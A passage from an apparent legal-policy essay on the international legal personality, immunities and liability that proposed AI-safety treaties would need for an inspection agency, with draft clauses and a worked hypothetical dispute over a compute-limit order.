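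Huang proposes building up in stages because the IAEA's founding treaty took years to negotiate and its members often deadlock. A staged approach may well be the only way to get agreement. But each protocol would need its own ratifications, and Huang does not discuss immunities. A state could join WAICO, accept the duty to submit models for evaluation, and still owe the evaluators no protection unless the protocol provided for it. The protocol should also specify whether the facility is part of WAICO or a separate legal person, since UNRWA had to contest a similar question in New York.

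### Two drafts for stopping superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, produced two draft treaties in 2025. One accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict some research. Both rely on inspectors who can enter a site quickly or remain on site with the chips.

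In one of the two drafts, the article that creates the agency has no clause on personality or immunities. The draft's supporters could reply that such clauses are routine work for foreign ministry lawyers, who have been copying them since 1947, and that a draft meant to start a debate should focus on what is new. They would be right about personality, because the 1949 reasoning would make such an agency a legal person even without a clause.

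The reply is much weaker on immunity. The standard clause leaves the details to a later agreement, and about 80 IAEA members still have not joined the IAEA's. A plan that depends on immediate inspections cannot wait for states to join such an agreement. Omitting immunity from the treaty would be worse still in Britain, where ministers may not by order grant an organisation more protection than the country's treaties require, so they could not use an order to protect the inspectors.

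Both designs also need a rule on liability. Continuous access to chips gives inspectors many chances to damage them or interrupt a legitimate run. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the agency alone would normally be liable, and a new agency would have little money to pay claims.

### Three other proposals

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would ban training any model with more than an agreed amount of computation. It leaves the parties to negotiate a second treaty to create an agency, so it understandably does not define the agency's legal status. The second treaty would need its own round of ratifications. The proposal also calls for whistleblower protections, but an engineer who reports an illegal training run to a foreign agency is neither its employee nor its expert on mission, so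 only national law would protect that engineer.

The Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation grew out of a campaign that published an open letter in 2023. The letter called for limits on training computation, a joint safety laboratory similar to CERN, access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance. It does not cover legal status. The laboratory would need its legal status settled first, since it would own expensive computers, employ researchers from rival countries and perhaps hold dangerous models. Its host country would want the kind of safety inspections France insisted on for ITER. The commission could perhaps start with little more than an office if it only read reports from governments.

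*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on national AI safety institutes instead of a new body. The institutes would oversee audits of any model above a computing threshold and could pause its development if the risks were unacceptable. They already exist, so this arrangement could start sooner than any of the other proposals. But their network is not a legal person, so a company contesting a pause would have to sue the government that ordered it.

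If each institute paused only companies in its own country, national law would be enough. For audits abroad, one sentence in the treaty could protect the team from arrest by having every party agree in advance to treat the team as a special mission.

| Proposal | Who checks compliance | Personality and immunity | Inspectors | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two superintelligence drafts | A new agency | Missing from the article that creates the agency in one draft | Central to both | Normally the agency alone, unless the treaty adds others |
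| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | A commission, alongside a joint laboratory | Not covered in the campaign's letter | The commission would need them to check sites | Normally the commission or laboratory |
| Compute cap treaty | The parties, until they agree on an agency | Left for later negotiation | Left for later negotiation | Each state for its own breaches |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National institutes | National law at home, state immunity abroad | National auditors, whom M could arrest | The auditors' government |

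### Clauses for the Agency

The Agency's founders could fill these gaps in about two pages. The clauses below cover only its legal status, and the sums of money are illustrative.

> **Personality.** The Agency has international legal personality. Each member shall treat it as a corporate body separate from its members, in its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction or control.

The Rome Statute grants the International Criminal Court personality in almost the same words, and the Court's immunities agreement also has an article on its legal status. The choice here is whether each member may decide the Agency's status in its national law. WIPO's founding treaty grants capacity only "in conformity with the laws of that State", so a land registry or a bank could dispute what WIPO is able to do. "Corporate body" rules out the tin creditors' claim that an organisation is just its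 members under another name. The phrase about other places comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW repeats it in a model agreement for its members. It would cover a data centre on M's military base abroad.

> **Inspectors.** Inspectors have the protections in Annex A in a member's territory from the day this treaty takes effect for that member. A member may reject a proposed inspector within thirty days of receiving the name, but not after the Agency has announced a visit.

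Putting the details in the treaty follows the chemical inspection rules and avoids the IAEA's long wait for a separate agreement. But it will lengthen the negotiations, because every interior ministry will want to read Annex A before its government signs.

> **Lawsuits.** The Agency is immune from suit, except over road accidents, tests it sells, and contracts that do not provide for arbitration. In those cases a successful claimant may collect from the Agency's funds. Any other seizure requires the council's consent.

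The combat aircraft convention supplies most of the exceptions and the rule about the council. The drafters have to choose whether immunity should apply in doubtful cases. General immunity with a list of exceptions automatically protects a new kind of inspection. A list of protected acts would favour claimants, but the Agency's methods will change faster than the treaty, and a court might find that the list does not include the latest method.

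> **Records.** The Agency's records are inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them. They include model weights, code, logs and test questions, in any format. No member may order a contractor to disclose them.

The European Forest Institute's agreement with Britain names programs and data, and the Hague centre's agreement protects documents whoever holds them. Any list of protected formats will go out of date, so the founders should put it in an annex and decide who can change that annex. The United Nations publishes revised annexes to the 1947 convention, but a revision binds a state only after that state accepts it. States are slow to extend the convention even to whole agencies, so a change to the Agency's annex should bind every member that does not object within ninety days. Some parliaments will dislike being bound because their government did not respond.

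> **Host.** The Agency shall conclude a headquarters agreement with H and may not receive confidential material until that agreement is in force. The agreement shall let H inspect the laboratory's safety systems.

WIPO's treaty also requires a headquarters agreement with Switzerland and any later host, but the article sets no deadline. The mediation organisation in Hong Kong worked for over a year before its host signed one. That was probably tolerable for mediators, but an inspectorate with a rival's secrets on its servers should not start work until its host has signed. H could then hold out for better terms while the Agency sat idle, so the founders should agree the text with H before they sign the treaty.

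> **Start.** A state may ratify only when its own law gives effect to these clauses. The treaty takes effect after fifteen ratifications.

The 1947 convention has the same requirement about national law, but nobody checks whether states comply. Here each state should have to list its legislation when it ratifies. The number of ratifications is harder to choose. If only three were required, as for WAICO, a handful of governments could appoint the director and write the rules for everyone who joined later. Requiring particular states to ratify would ensure that the Agency had something to inspect, but it would give each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify and has still not taken effect. Requiring any fifteen states to ratify is a compromise, but it does not guarantee that either the United States or China will be among them.

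> **Official acts.** The director decides whether an act was official, and the member concerned shall pass the decision to its courts within two days. A court may ask the review panel to reconsider it. The director shall waive immunity if there is good evidence that someone has stolen confidential material.

The first sentence builds on the presumption from the Cumaraswamy case. The clause sets a two-day limit because Malaysia did not tell its court about the UN Secretary-General's finding of immunity in that case. The clause removes the final decision on immunity from the director without giving it to a national judge.

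> **Redress.** A company may challenge a finding or order before a panel of three independent members. The panel shall decide within ten days and may lift the order. It may award up to 20 million dollars for serious carelessness.

The International Law Commission's draft guidelines recommend such a remedy, and European courts check for one before accepting an organisation's immunity. The limit keeps the Agency solvent but makes companies bear the largest losses.

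> **Debts.** Members are not liable for the Agency's debts. They shall keep a guarantee fund of 50 million dollars and refill it within a year of any payment.

The Arab Monetary Fund's treaty limits its members' liability in a similar way, but sets up no such fund for creditors. Huang points to another method, from the International Space Station, where the partners have waived claims against each other. That works among governments that all have equipment in the same structure and face similar risks. It would not help a company that has no equipment in the Agency's laboratory and never agreed to waive anything.

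> **Disputes with members.** Either side may take a dispute over these clauses to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. If one side has not named an arbitrator after thirty days, the President of the International Court of Justice shall name one.

The agreement for the UN's centre in The Hague has this rule. Several states that refuse compulsory jurisdiction elsewhere would probably object to it here, so the treaty should forbid reservations to this clause.

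> **Leaving.** A member may leave after one year's notice. After it leaves, the Agency's records in its territory remain inviolable, and the Agency's staff remain immune for past official acts.

WAICO's treaty also requires a year's notice of withdrawal and, as Magliveras explains, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. The Agency's clause lists the obligations that should continue after a member leaves, because a former member's courts might otherwise decide that immunity ended with membership.

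### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose M has ratified this treaty, which also limits how much computation a company may use to train one model. On day 1 the Agency announces a visit to the company in M. M's government wants to keep out the inspector from N, but its thirty-day period to object ended months ago. The team arrives on day 2 and leaves on day 4 with copies of the training logs. The Agency stores an encrypted backup with a cloud provider in M.

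On day 6 the Agency reports that the training run has reached 130 per cent of the limit and orders the company to stop, which leaves chips that cost 2 million dollars a day standing idle.

The next morning, the company sues the Agency and the inspector for damages in M's courts. It asks the judge to suspend the order and make the cloud provider hand over the backup. It also alleges that the inspector sold part of the logs to a competitor. The judge, who has never heard of the treaty, freezes the $3 million that the Agency keeps in a local bank. The same day, the company asks the review panel to lift the order.

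On day 8 the director certifies that the visit, the report and the order were official acts, and that there is no evidence of any sale. M's government delivers the certificate to the court on day 10. The judge dismisses the claims about the report and the order, partly because the company can go to the panel, and leaves the provider alone.

The alleged sale is a harder question. Selling secrets can never be part of an inspector's job, so if an accusation alone were enough, any company could get round the immunity by alleging a sale. The judge asks the review panel, which finds that the company has offered only a rumour, so the inspector stays immune. The company can try again if it finds evidence of a payment.

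On day 17 the panel rules on the order itself. The inspectors had counted one group of chips twice because it appears in the logs under two names. Without the error, the run is at 90 per cent of the limit, so the panel lifts the order. It also finds that the inspectors were seriously careless, because the company had given them an inventory that showed both names. The chips have been idle for eleven days at a cost of 22 million dollars, and the company receives the maximum of 20 million. Each of the Agency's fifty members has to pay 400,000 dollars to refill the guarantee fund.

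The company then asks the judge to take the missing 2 million from the frozen account. The treaty does not allow that without the council's consent, but M's constitution guarantees full compensation for loss, and the judge holds that the constitution prevails. When M ratified the treaty, its officials listed their new immunity statute but did not think about the constitution. The Agency asks for arbitration on day 30. M does not name an arbitrator, so the President of the International Court of Justice appoints one for it on day 60. Six months later the arbitrators order M to have the account released, and M complies. Until then, the Agency pays its bills in M from its account in H.

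If M had refused, the Agency could have complained to the other members but could not have forced M to pay. The company is still 2 million dollars short, and M's constitution entitles it to that money. M will have to pay it from its own treasury, because M agreed to the compensation limit and the company did not.
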